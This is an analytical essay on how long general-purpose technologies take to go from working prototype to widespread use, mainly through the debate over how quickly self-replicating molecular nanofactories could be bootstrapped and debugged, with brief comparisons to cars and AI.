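# How fast a general-purpose technology can go from working prototype to widespread use, and why the speed matters for governance

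## The stages between a prototype and widespread use

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy can use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity and computing are the usual examples. Such a technology begins as a prototype, the first device that performs the essential function, whatever its cost, speed or reliability. Engineers then have to turn the prototype into a product, find its faults and build factories, and people have to buy the product and learn what it is good for. The transition interval is the time from the first working prototype to widespread use.

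Writers disagree about how short the interval between a working prototype and widespread use could become. A few expect it to shrink to weeks or months for some future technologies. Others expect years of testing, or decades while users and institutions adapt. The first detailed dispute was about molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of making things with machines that position molecules under programmed control. There is now a similar dispute about artificial intelligence (AI).

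### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in their 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies*. As Jovanovic and Rousseau summarise it, such a technology should spread to most sectors, improve over time and so keep lowering its users' costs, and make it easier to invent and produce other things.

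Electricity is clearly a general-purpose technology. It lights houses, drives factory machinery and smelts aluminium, it became much cheaper over several decades, and it supported the growth of refrigeration and broadcasting. The transistor, the electronic switch and amplifier that Bell Labs first demonstrated in 1947, also qualifies, though less directly. Hardly anyone buys a transistor for its own sake. It reached most of the economy inside radios, computers and telephones, which people first had to invent and sell.

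The zip fastener is used in trousers, tents and suitcases, and manufacturers have improved it since the 1890s, so one could argue that it meets the first two criteria for a general-purpose technology, wide use and continued improvement. It fails the third, because it does one job and no large family of later inventions depends on it. To bring zips into widespread use, a maker has to do little more than persuade some clothing firms to adopt them. A general-purpose technology also has to wait for other people's inventions, as Bento and Wilson (2016) observe of the stationary steam engine in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*.

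All three marks are easiest to see in hindsight. Anyone who calls a new prototype "general-purpose" is making a forecast.

### From invention to diffusion

This section distinguishes four stages. Invention is the discovery of a method that could work. A prototype shows that the method does work, at least once. The production system is the factories, tools, supplies and procedures that make the technology reliably and in quantity. Diffusion is the technology's spread among users, including both how many people use it (breadth) and how much they rely on it (depth).

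*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the sequence slightly differently. It distinguishes invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which use grows). In slides based on the paper, Narayanan gives an example of each: large language models, then an AI code editor, then individuals making simple apps with AI, then software tailored to each user. The scheme has no separate stage for manufacturing, which suits software because a firm can copy a program at almost no cost. The firm still has to build the product, and its customers still have to change how they work.

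### When the clock starts and stops

Much of the disagreement about historical speed comes from the choice of dates, and the passenger car is a good illustration. Bento and Wilson collected several possible start and end points for its formative phase, the years of experiment and small-scale production before large-scale growth. The earliest start is Amédée Bollée's steam vehicle of 1873. A later one is 1888, when Benz cars first went on sale in series. For the end, one candidate is 1911, when cars had reached 2.5% of American households. Another is 1937, when the number of cars produced to date reached a tenth of its eventual level, and a third is 1955, when their combined engine capacity did the same. The dates give these intervals, in years:

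| Start | 2.5% of households (1911) | A tenth of eventual units (1937) | A tenth of eventual engine capacity (1955) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vehicle (1873) | 38 | 64 | 82 |
| First serial sales (1888) | 23 | 49 | 67 |

So the car took 23 years or 82, depending on the dates chosen, or 15 if the count ends at the first serial sale. Across the sixteen technologies in the study, the average is 22 years with the study's preferred dates and 75 with the widest ones.

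Bento and Wilson's preferred dates for the car are 1888 and 1911. They chose these two indicators partly because the data exist for nearly every technology in the sample, which makes comparison possible. But they acknowledge that measuring from the start of serial sales leaves out the development work between the prototype and the first regular product. That work is a large part of the dispute about transition speed.

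Counting from the first device can include long periods when there was little demand for the technology. The first wind turbine dates from 1887, and the data show no serial production until Danish manufacturers began it in 1977. Those ninety years probably reflect cheap coal and weak demand at least as much as any difficulty in building turbines. The car figures also mix countries, since the early vehicles are French and German and the users are American.

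The end point is no easier to define. Few people would call car use widespread when only 2.5% of households had one. A threshold of 10% or 50% of households is closer to the ordinary meaning and is reached later. If the threshold is instead a share of the eventual total, nobody can tell at the time that it has been reached. An official in 1937 could not have known that American car production had just passed a tenth of its final level.

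Many people can start using a technology long before they use it much. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The technology had reached that many people within two years of its first mass-market product, but most of them used it infrequently, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A claim about how fast a technology spreads is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it refers to the number of users or the hours of use.

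### Adding up the stages

If the stages run one after another, the transition interval is a simple sum:

*transition interval = design + debugging + factory building + adoption*

Design covers turning a prototype into a product and planning the factory that will make it. Debugging means finding and fixing the faults that appear only when someone builds and runs the design. Factory building puts the production system in place. Adoption runs from the first sales to the chosen threshold of use.

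The interval can be shorter than the sum of its stages even if nobody works faster. One way to shorten it is design-ahead, which means designing products and factories before the tools that could build them exist, so that this work takes place before the interval begins. The other is to run stages in parallel, for instance by starting on the factory while engineers are still debugging the product.

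The interval from prototype to widespread use shrinks when some of the work is done before the prototype exists or when stages overlap. Suppose design takes three years, debugging four, factory building three and adoption ten. If these stages run one after another, starting from the prototype, the interval is twenty years. If engineers do two of the three design years before the prototype exists, it falls to eighteen. If factory construction also begins halfway through debugging, those two stages overlap by two years and the interval falls to sixteen.

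Suppose that a new kind of machinery cuts factory building from three years to one month. This shortens the transition by only about eleven months, because two of the three years already overlapped with debugging and the factory still has to wait for a design that works. The transition still takes about fifteen years, ten of which are spent on adoption. If buyers needed only one year instead of ten, it would take about six years.

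These savings also carry a risk. If a factory is built during debugging, engineers may find a fault in it a year later and have to rebuild part of it. Design done before the prototype relies on guesses about how the prototype will behave. Simulation can catch some faults early, but the rest are left for debugging. Disagreements about transition speed are mostly about which of the four terms is largest and how far it can shrink.

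### Molecular manufacturing as the test case

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a solution and letting them collide. In molecular manufacturing, machines would instead hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen places in a chosen order. "Atomically precise manufacturing" means roughly the same thing. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analysed it technically in *Nanosystems* (1992). A 2015 review, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, describes the mature form Drexler has in mind as a machine, desktop-sized or larger, that takes in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon and nitrogen and assembles objects from a data file, as a 3D printer does.

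The basic unit would be a fabricator, a hypothetical nanoscale machine that builds small parts molecule by molecule and can copy itself. Drexler originally called such machines "assemblers", and those able to copy themselves "replicators", according to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*.

A single fabricator would be too slow to make household goods. Even at a million atoms per second, it would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, therefore worked out how a very large number of fabricators might work together in a tabletop nanofactory. Each fabricator, about 200 nanometres across, would make one block of roughly its own size. Small robotic cranes would join eight blocks into one twice as wide, larger cranes would join eight of those, and so on until the blocks were about five centimetres across.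 Phoenix proposed building the factory by bootstrapping, in which the first fabricator builds a device about twice its size, that device builds one twice as large again, and so on for about sixty steps until the nanofactory is complete.

Nobody has built a fabricator, and GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether anyone could. It cites a US National Academy of Sciences report that identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict such systems' speeds, error rates and range of reactions. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, although its brief discussion seems to be more about the free-moving assemblers in Drexler's first book than about factories. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued against Drexler in a published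 exchange of letters, but none of GiveWell's interviewees described the exchange as conclusive. Two of those interviewees, the physicists Philip Moriarty and Richard Jones, had narrower doubts. Moriarty thought the method would work only for a limited range of materials, and Jones was sceptical that soft machines made of biological molecules could lead to the stiff ones Drexler wants.

Experiments have advanced since then. *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Posch, 2026) reports on carbon structures made by direct mechanical manipulation with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip is fine enough to image and move single atoms. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). These results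 are still a long way from a machine that makes machine parts, let alone one that copies itself. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), a sympathetic anniversary survey, still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

The nanofactory may be impossible to build, but it became the test case because it takes one stage, building production capacity, to an extreme. A car plant cannot make another car plant, which needs concrete, presses and machine tools from many other firms. A nanofactory would consist of the same materials that it handles, so it could make another nanofactory. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle conclude that such machines would therefore cost no more to make than the goods they produce.

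Capacity would then grow by doubling. Ten doublings turn one factory into about a thousand, and thirty turn it into about a billion. The total time is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, which is how long a production system takes to build as much capacity as it already has. With a doubling time of hours, building factories adds little to the total, so Phoenix could calculate a minimum of about forty days from fabricator to nanofactory if every design worked the first time. He hoped that debugging would be fairly quick but gave no figure for it. Nobody could count the faults to be fixed, because no complete fabricator design existed. He called the existing designs "hypothetical and incompletely specified".

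Rawstern (2003) reported in *All About Bootstrapping* that Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which treated the speed of nanofactory development as a key area of study. People in this debate had to argue about each stage in advance and make numerical estimates for some of them, because they could not look up the dates as historians of the car could.

The transition interval matters for governance because of its relation to two other quantities, adjustment time and lead. Adjustment time is the time available for laws, institutions, firms and workers to adapt before a technology is in wide use. It can exceed the transition interval if preparation begins before the prototype works. Lead is the time by which the first developer is ahead of the next. A six-month lead matters much more when the transition takes six weeks than when it takes twenty years.

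## The case for a transition of weeks or months

The shortest estimates of the transition interval come from people who study molecular manufacturing. They expect engineers working at a normal pace to finish most of the design work before the first fabricator exists, and fabricators to do most of the factory building by copying themselves.

### Drexler's reasons for expecting a sudden change

In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2006) gives three reasons why self-copying fabricators would bring sudden change. They could copy themselves fast enough to become abundant within days. They would build with atoms, which are standard parts that scientists already understand well. Engineers could prepare designs in advance and build them as soon as the first machine worked. Since the machines could make almost anything, Drexler feared that the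 first state to have them could quickly build a decisive military force.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces Drexler's arithmetic for how fast a self-copying machine could multiply. The machine's parts come to fewer than 150 million atoms, and Drexler assumes a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, the number of machines would double 36 times in those ten hours, reaching about 69 billion. Together they would weigh about a milligram, but another thirty doublings, a little over eight hours, would bring them to more than a tonne if the supply of chemicals kept up.

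Ordinary components often fail unexpectedly because of flaws in the material. A fabricator would put nearly every atom in its proper place, so every copy of a part would be the same, and an engineer could calculate how the part would behave before it was made. Cosmic rays would still knock atoms loose, so Drexler suggests including spares. He imagines a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With six cables the bridge would last about ten years, and with ten it would last more than ten million years. Spares would not help against a design mistake, since every copy would share it, so he also suggests running several independent designs side by side. This makes the product more reliable but multiplies the design work.

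By 2006 Drexler had changed his mind about tiny self-replicating devices. In the letter that opens the anniversary edition, he calls them needlessly complex and inefficient, and describes desktop factories instead. A ten-kilogram factory would make ten kilograms of products in hours or less, so the number of factories could still double quickly. He also describes a gradual route to such factories through DNA and protein engineering, with each step useful in itself, but he expects a burst of change past a certain threshold. If he is right about the route, people will have been using earlier versions of the technology for some time before the first desktop factory. The transition could then look sudden or gradual, depending on which version counts as the prototype.

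### From one fabricator to a tabletop factory

In 2003, Phoenix worked out how many steps lie between one fabricator and a useful factory, which Drexler had not done. Phoenix assumes a working fabricator and counts in product cycles, where one cycle is the time a fabricator needs to build a block of about its own size.

The first steps would be delicate laboratory work. Phoenix suggests watching the fabricator with an electron microscope or a scanning-probe microscope. Carbon nanotubes laid on its surface would supply electricity, and two glass needles with tips about 30 nanometres wide would carry chemicals past it in solution. The fabricator has room inside its casing to build two copies of itself, which Phoenix would have it join side by side in a single shell. The shell gives the pair more room to work, so they can build something twice as large again. The small devices do not need spare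 parts or their own computers, and each doubling takes only two cycles.

After twelve doublings there are 4,096 fabricators in a flat sheet. They build the first production module, a box about 16 micrometres long with its own computer and 8,192 working fabricators. The module also holds nearly 5,000 spares, because background radiation will disable some of the machinery. The factory then grows by adding modules, and at full size it contains about 18 trillion of them.

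| Stage | Doublings | Cycles per doubling | Total cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fabricator to 4,096 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| First production module | – | – | 3 |
| One module to a full nanofactory | 44 | 5 or 6 | 220 to 264 |
| Whole sequence | | | 247 to 291 |

The later doublings take longer because a complete factory contains a lot besides working fabricators. Phoenix estimates that the factory has a mass of 9.4 kilograms and produces about 4 kilograms per cycle, so it needs four or five cycles to make a factory of twice its own mass. He adds one more cycle to replace blocks that radiation has damaged during construction.

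Phoenix rounds the total to between 250 and 300 cycles. At three hours each, they would take 31 to 38 days, which he gives as about 40. For most of that time the factory would be too small to be of much use. After 17 days it could make about a milligram per cycle, and a week before the end it would make only a few grams.

Phoenix thinks that engineers could complete the nanofactory design, and detailed plans for the bootstrapping, before anyone had a fabricator. Apart from the fabricator, the design is mechanical, and mechanics is a mature science. The bootstrapping sequence involves about sixty devices that follow only two basic plans, one for the production module and one for stacking modules around the machinery that joins their blocks, so most of the devices should need little new engineering. *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, an announcement of the paper by Treder, a colleague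 at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quotes Phoenix as saying that everything except the fabricator mechanism is well within current engineering practice, but that the fabricator would need significant research.

### The assumptions behind the forty days

Phoenix based the three-hour cycle on Ralph Merkle's estimate for an assembler that does not exist. Merkle calculated that his design would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms. The machine would be driven by ten million pressure pulses a second in a fluid, and Merkle thought its internal mechanism could run ten times faster if the pulse rate did not limit it. At that speed, placing a billion atoms would take about three hours, and a solid block of 1.4 billion atoms would take nearly four. Merkle also told Phoenix that a hundredfold increase "should work if you're careful", which would mean a cycle of about 15 minutes, but Phoenix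 thought this might be too optimistic. Drexler had assumed one hour for a factory with more advanced machinery. Phoenix calls his own figure "plausible, though not defensible".

His forty days also depend on every design working the first time. The next table relaxes both assumptions. It shows the total in days for 300 cycles and sixty devices if engineers spend no time, a day or a week debugging each device before it builds the next.

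| Length of one cycle | No debugging | One day per device | One week per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 63 | 423 |
| 3 hours | 38 | 98 | 458 |
| 28 hours | 350 | 410 | 770 |

If each device takes a week to debug, the transition to a nanofactory takes more than a year, even with extremely fast fabricators. Phoenix's case therefore depends more on quick debugging than on the three-hour cycle.

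Phoenix expects debugging to be quick because new prototypes would take so little time to build. He compares two kinds of computer chip. A custom chip can take several months to make and may be useless if it contains a mistake, so its designers often spend months simulating it first. A field-programmable gate array is a general-purpose chip that engineers can reconfigure in seconds by loading a file, so they often skip formal simulation, try the design, see what fails and correct it. Phoenix argues that if a nanofactory could build a prototype in a day or less, its users could work in much the same way. He accepts that products as complicated as modern software would have about as many bugs, and that engineers might find it very hard to inspect the inside of a finished block.

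The comparison also holds fairly well for the bootstrapping. When one device in the sequence fails, the smaller device that built it is still there and can build a corrected version in six to eighteen hours. It is much harder to say how long engineers would need to find the cause, particularly in the earliest devices, which they could observe only through a microscope. But they probably wouldn't need sixty separate investigations, because most problems should occur at the few points where the design changes, such as the first production module, which adds computers and spare fabricators.

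In November 2003 Phoenix gave Rawstern an estimate that does seem to include some debugging. He said an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could probably produce a fabricator in four or five years, and a nanofactory "in another three months or so". If fabrication takes forty of those ninety days, about fifty remain for the other work on sixty devices, or less than a day each. He did not explain how he arrived at three months. He also said that molecular manufacturing would become a general-purpose technology "almost overnight", and that governments would have no time to make policy unless they had prepared it beforehand.

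In his 2003 paper, Phoenix presents this result as an answer to Kaehler, who argued in 1996 that the need to test each new product and technique would prevent any sudden jump. But Phoenix showed only that building the factory need not take long. His reply on testing is just a reasonable expectation about how engineers would work.

### A planned sequence of better designs

Phoenix's factory grows by repeating nearly the same design. It would grow faster if each machine built a better one. In 1999 J. Storrs Hall of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing worked out how much time this could save. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, starts from a simple relation:

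*g = s / (n × a)*

Here *g* is the time a machine takes to copy itself, *s* is the number of assembly operations needed to build it, *n* is the number of working units it contains, such as robot arms, and *a* is the number of operations each unit performs per second. A machine with twice as many arms copies itself no faster if it is also twice as large, because *s* and *n* both double. It does copy itself faster if the extra units are specialised, as on an assembly line, because they can be simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm.

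Hall compares two self-copying machines at opposite extremes of complexity. The simple one is a single robot arm with a radio-like receiver for instructions. It contains about ten million atoms and copies itself in 28 hours. The number of machines would have to double 60 times, over 69 days, to reach what he counts as useful output, 10²⁰ atom placements per second. The complex machine combines about a hundred specialised production lines and contains two trillion atoms. In theory, it could copy itself in 2 milliseconds and reach the same output in 34 milliseconds.

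Nobody could build the complex machine by hand, so Hall proposes a sequence of designs leading up to it. Suppose each design is 5.8 times as complex as the one before and copies itself in half the time. The first machine takes 56 hours to double twice, and the resulting four machines need about 40 more hours to build one machine of the next design. The first stage therefore takes roughly 100 hours, the second 50, the third 25, and so on. The total never exceeds a fixed limit, however many designs there are, so Hall calls the scheme "Zeno's Factory". He puts the limit at a week and a half, although the terms he lists add up to only 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

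According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, about 25 successive designs separate the simplest system from the fastest. Freitas and Merkle also describe Hall's factory growing in four stages, starting as a small framework with one assembly robot and a pile of parts. By the fourth stage, it would have assembly lines, pipes and conveyor belts, and could discard everything from the second stage. Engineers would have to develop far more new machinery for Hall's factory than for Phoenix's repeated modules.

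Hall recognises that all of these designs would have to be ready at almost the same time, so design time is the real limit. The sequence saves little time by comparison. Using the simple machine alone takes 69 days, and the full sequence cuts this by about two months but requires two dozen extra designs. If engineers started those designs after the first machine existed, they would have to finish one every two or three days just to break even. The sequence is therefore worth using only if the designs already exist and work. Building the factory would then take about a week, and the speed of the transition would depend almost entirely on design and debugging.

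### Enough nanofactories for everyone

Phoenix argues that the step from one working nanofactory to widespread use would also be short, because the factory could make more factories. According to the summary in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, each copy could take as little as twelve hours. At that rate, 33 doublings would turn one factory into more than eight billion, about one per person, in roughly 17 days, though energy would run short well before then.

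Phoenix estimates that putting one atom in place uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Friction is the largest part of this figure, which includes a generous allowance for error. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so building it takes 5 × 10⁸ joules, or 140 kilowatt-hours. He expects the total with cooling to stay below 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so an 8-kilogram factory takes up to 2,000 kilowatt-hours to make. A large, one-gigawatt power station supplies 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, which he says is enough to make 12,000 factories.

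He concludes that the world's population could have enough factories within a few months, provided the chemical feedstock is easy to produce. Making one factory for each of eight billion people would take about 16,000 terawatt-hours. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), citing the energy think-tank Ember, gives world electricity demand in 2025 as 31,779 terawatt-hours, so the factories would take about half of a year's electricity to make. To make them all in three months, the world would have to generate electricity at twice its present rate and use it for nothing else. The claim is much easier to believe if people share, because making one factory for every ten people would take only about 5% of a year's supply.

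These figures cover only making the factories, and running them is a bigger problem. At full speed each one draws about 200 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary house, and Phoenix suggests running home models more slowly. If people used all the electricity now generated to run nanofactories, at 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, each person would get about 16 kilograms of products a year. Limited electricity could therefore leave nanofactories idle most of the time, even if every home had one.

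Phoenix's answer is that the factories would build their own power supply. The blogger selenite0 had argued that power and cooling equipment would slow the copying considerably. Phoenix replied in the comments in September 2004 that anyone building thousands of nanofactories would need a new source of power, which was why his paper had discussed solar collectors. These would use a lightweight lens to focus sunlight on a diamond device that turns heat into electricity. He expected a collector to produce as much energy as was used to make it within a few days.

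If that is right, collectors could multiply fast enough to meet the three-month schedule. Suppose a collector takes three days to generate the energy needed to make it, and all its output goes into making more collectors. Capacity then doubles every three days, and one gigawatt grows to the roughly 7,400 that the schedule requires in 13 doublings, or 39 days. At Phoenix's four square miles per gigawatt, the collectors would cover about 30,000 square miles, roughly the area of Scotland.

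A collector could repay the energy used to make it this quickly only if it were very light. By Phoenix's figures for desert sunlight and efficiency, a square metre would produce about 2.3 kilowatt-hours a day. For a three-day payback, the fabricated part of that square metre could weigh no more than 28 grams, about a third as much as the same area of ordinary office paper. A diamond film might be strong enough at that weight, but nobody has made such a collector. Someone would also have to find the land, install the equipment and connect it. For comparison, Argus Media reports that world solar generation grew by 30% in 2025. At that rate, it doubles in a little over two and a half years.

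Phoenix also says he cannot estimate the cost or availability of feedstock without knowing how the first fabricator works. Eight billion factories would contain about 64 million tonnes of material. Ultrapure complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars per gram, which would put the material for one factory in the millions. He expects the fabricators to use something simpler, because small molecules are easier to sort, and notes that nanofactories could build compact chemical plants to make the feedstock more cheaply.

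### The forecasts that failed

In the 2003 interview with Rawstern, Phoenix expected that someone would have built a fabricator before 2015, and said that it would be possible "certainly by 2020". He thought that by 2010 computers and microscopes would have improved enough for a new project to succeed in three years for well under a billion dollars, which even a company could afford. Others were similarly hopeful. In March 2004 James von Ehr, the chief executive of Zyvex, announced a ten-year plan to build a molecular assembler, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He admitted that it replaced an earlier and more ambitious plan.

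Nobody had built a fabricator by late 2026. Phoenix noted in 2003 that laboratory work had not come close to making complex parts. One experiment he cited, from 2000, used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to drive every step of a single chemical reaction. The newer experiments on carbon structures and single molecules have not produced a machine part either.

The plans for getting from these experiments to a factory are also at an early stage. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group around Freitas and Merkle, says that the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to a working nanofactory came out in 2025. The description was probably written earlier, because *Nanofactory Roadmap* (Freitas and Merkle 2006), a web page that has since been updated, lists a research proposal of this kind with the dates 2008 and 2025. Two companion reports, from 2009 and 2010,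 survey the equipment for placing atoms one by one and the single-atom tips it would use. Work on these tips comes well before work on a machine that can copy itself.

The missed dates are mainly evidence of how hard it is to build a first fabricator. Lewis (2009) observes that Phoenix's design avoids the question of how to build one. The forty-day and three-month estimates both start from a working fabricator, so nobody has been able to test them yet. A longer wait could shorten the transition that follows, because engineers would have more years to prepare designs and better computers to do it with.

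The estimate of four or five years also remains untested, strictly speaking, because it assumed a very large programme and no government started one. Drexler complains in his 2006 letter that the organisers of the main American nanotechnology initiative had refused to fund the idea. But Phoenix's prediction for 2015 did not depend on such a programme. He believed the rewards were so large, and the technology so simple, that someone would build a fabricator almost as soon as it was possible. He was wrong about the difficulty, how others would see the rewards, or both.

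This counts somewhat against the three-month estimate. Phoenix described the fabricator as "just a few reactions and a few mechanisms", and he used the same sort of judgement in expecting little trouble with the sixty devices that would follow. His forecast for the fabricator allowed at most twelve years from 2003, and 23 have passed, so he underestimated that task by a factor of at least about two. The same error would turn three months into six. If he was wrong about the later steps by a factor of ten, the nanofactory would take two and a half years, which is still very fast by the standards of the car.

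## The case for years of testing after the first prototype

Phoenix arrives at forty days by assuming that about sixty devices in a row work the first time. People who expect a slower transition can accept that fabricators would copy themselves quickly, but they doubt that the designs prepared for the first fabricator would be right. They think engineers would need years to find the errors.

### Kaehler's argument against the two-week revolution

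Ted Kaehler, a programmer who had helped develop the Smalltalk language, made this case in a 1996 book chapter. He disputed what enthusiasts called the "two-week revolution", the idea that the first working assembler would transform the world in about two weeks because people would already have designed everything it would make.

Kaehler begins with software, which computers can copy without getting a single bit wrong but which programmers still spend a long time debugging. Putting every atom in its proper place would likewise eliminate manufacturing faults but not design faults. Phoenix largely agrees, and expects products to fail mainly because of problems like software bugs, which engineers can usually find only by testing the whole product. Nanotechnology, he writes, "can neither help nor hinder this process", except by leaving room for small built-in diagnostic devices.

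Kaehler traces these faults to two sources. Sometimes designers misunderstand how something behaves, and the factory builds their misunderstanding into the product. Other times each part works alone but interferes with others. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Phoenix estimates that a block 200 nanometres across could hold 8,000 parts, while a four-cylinder car engine has about 450. That makes 32 million possible pairs in the block and about 100,000 in the engine. Most pairs never affect each other, and Phoenix proposes spacing working units apart to keep it that way, but someone still has to find the exceptions.

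Kaehler expects errors in early fabrication as well as in design, so when a device failed, engineers would first have to work out whether the design was wrong or they had a bad copy. In Merkle's assembler, which Phoenix used as his starting point, the outer wall is a single sheet of 25 million atoms, and one misplaced atom could let in contaminants that ruin the work inside. Even if the machine misplaced only one atom in 25 million, just 37% or so of the walls would be flawless. Each assembler makes two copies and then destroys itself to release them, so at that rate the machines would die out.

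Phoenix infers that any fabricator able to copy itself must already have a very low error rate. If so, engineers will have dealt with most process errors before the transition begins. But a prototype only has to perform the essential function, however unreliably. The first fabricator might build only one good part in ten, and the years spent improving it would then count as part of the transition.

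Kaehler thinks design-ahead adds to the uncertainty because each untested layer of design rests on another. Phoenix describes six levels of design for a nanofactory, from single parts up to the folds that let the finished product open out. If each level had an independent 80% chance of being right, all six would be right only about a quarter of the time. A mistake in a lower level could also make much of the work above it useless.

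Kaehler compares this with trying to design personal computer software in 1950, when only a handful of computers existed and none had a mouse or a graphical display. A good team could have worked out methods of sorting or arithmetic that are still useful. But to write a word processor, it would have had to guess how much memory the machine had, what the screen could show and what an untrained person would want to do with it.

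Kaehler thinks investors would recognise this risk and refuse to pay for many untested layers. Designers would then stay only slightly ahead of what already worked, so the stock of finished designs that the two-week revolution needs would not exist.

A chapter published by the Foresight Institute quotes John Walker, a supporter of molecular manufacturing and a founder of the software company Autodesk, who said that even technologies with enormous potential can "lie dormant" unless they reward their pioneers along the way. Integrated circuits developed quickly, he said, partly because each advance found an immediate market. He expected molecular electronics to make money in the same way. But a technology that develops like this goes through many products, each tested by its buyers, before it reaches anything like a nanofactory.

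A government could pay for untested designs if it thought the potential gain was large enough. Phoenix recommends that any project to build an assembler run a parallel project on the nanofactory, which he expects to take a fraction of the effort. No government has started such a programme. This fits Kaehler's prediction but is weak evidence for it, because most potential funders doubted the basic idea. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the wider scientific community as extremely sceptical of Drexler's assembler designs and names the Nanofactory Collaboration as one of the few teams to try to build one.

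Kaehler grants that good engineering practice could shorten the testing. Simulation finds some faults before anyone builds the device, design rules keep designers within known safe limits, and modules let them test a component once and use it many times. Phoenix relies on all three. He would assemble most products from a small set of tested standard blocks, stiff enough that engineers wouldn't have to simulate every joint.

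This concession narrows the disagreement to how many bugs would get through, since both men expect these methods to catch some and miss others. Kaehler's position is stronger for the first few devices, because engineers usually derive design rules from experience with a working process, and they would have no such experience before the first fabricator. Phoenix's position is stronger later in the sequence, when each device is mostly a larger arrangement of things that already work.

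### The 2004 exchange about the nanofactory

selenite0, whom Phoenix addresses as Karl, brought similar doubts to Phoenix's own design in 2004. He thought that the basic nanofactory could be made to work. He did not think it could copy itself at anything like the speed Phoenix described, and he published supporting calculations. Phoenix replied at length in the comments on 14 September, and selenite0 answered six days later.

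selenite0 and Phoenix first disagreed about what has to be copied. selenite0 had assumed that a nanofactory would plug into the existing electricity grid and give off as little heat as possible. Phoenix explained that it would draw too much power for an ordinary socket and would send its coolant through "a rather large cooling plant", whose mass he had not calculated. selenite0 thought this made the problem worse, because a new factory is useless without its power supply and cooling, and copying the factory itself would probably take only a small part of the total time.

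The size of this effect depends on whether nanofactories can make the power and cooling equipment. Suppose they can, and the equipment weighs ten times as much as the 9.4-kilogram factory. At 4 kilograms every three hours, one factory would need a little over three days to produce another factory and its equipment, compared with twelve hours or less for a factory alone. Thirty-three doublings, enough for one factory per person, would still take only about three and a half months, instead of 17 days. If ordinary firms had to supply the pumps and generators, the number of working nanofactories could grow only as fast as those firms could deliver them. Engineers would also have to debug the support equipment.

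Phoenix complained that critics often choose a difficult design and then treat its difficulties as limits on the whole technology. For example, selenite0 had worried about making electromagnets out of carbon, and Phoenix replied that tiny electrostatic motors would be far more powerful for their size, so nobody would need electromagnets. This is a fair answer to a claim that something is impossible, but it is weaker evidence that engineers would settle on the easier design quickly, or that the design would work once they chose it.

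Several of the smaller arguments show how faults get into a design. Phoenix had written that moving blocks through the factory would take only a few seconds. selenite0 calculated that even with many cranes working in parallel, assembly would take 23 minutes. If he was right, the forty days would grow by no more than about five, because the slow step is making the blocks. selenite0 had also feared that fluid might stagnate beside the fabricators and leave them short of raw material. Phoenix admitted that he "forgot to calculate it in the paper", but said he had since done so and found the supply more than sufficient. They dealt with these points in a week without building anything, which somewhat supports designing ahead. They did not settle how a folded nanofactory would open. Phoenix said it would simply inflate, and selenite0 could not see how rigid panels could do that.

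According to selenite0, work on the nanofactory could not begin until the first fabricator was complete. Phoenix disagreed, arguing that engineers would have good simulations of the fabricator's mechanical behavior, with known limits on the error, and could allow for that error by overdesigning the factory a bit. If they were unsure how much vibration or coolant flow to expect, they could design for more than they thought necessary. selenite0 replied that simulations cannot identify "unknown unknowns", which he considered the biggest problem in developing any new technology.

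Overdesign works when engineers have identified an effect but miscalculated its size. If the machinery gives off 30% more heat than they calculated, a cooling system with 50% spare capacity will cope. Spare cooling doesn't help with an effect they left out of the simulation. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* makes the related point that physical laws have very different practical effects at different scales, so nanoscale machines could meet obstacles that no manufacturer has faced before.

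selenite0 suggested where the surprises might come from. The chemical supply could contain contaminants, reactive molecules could leak into the vacuum, and pieces could break off experimental products. Phoenix had said that a routine breakdown would require either a chemical bond to break under low strain, which was "vanishingly unlikely", or a mistake in the automation, which engineers could find and correct. selenite0 thought this was the wrong approach to reliability, because some errors always occur and a machine has to be able to handle them.

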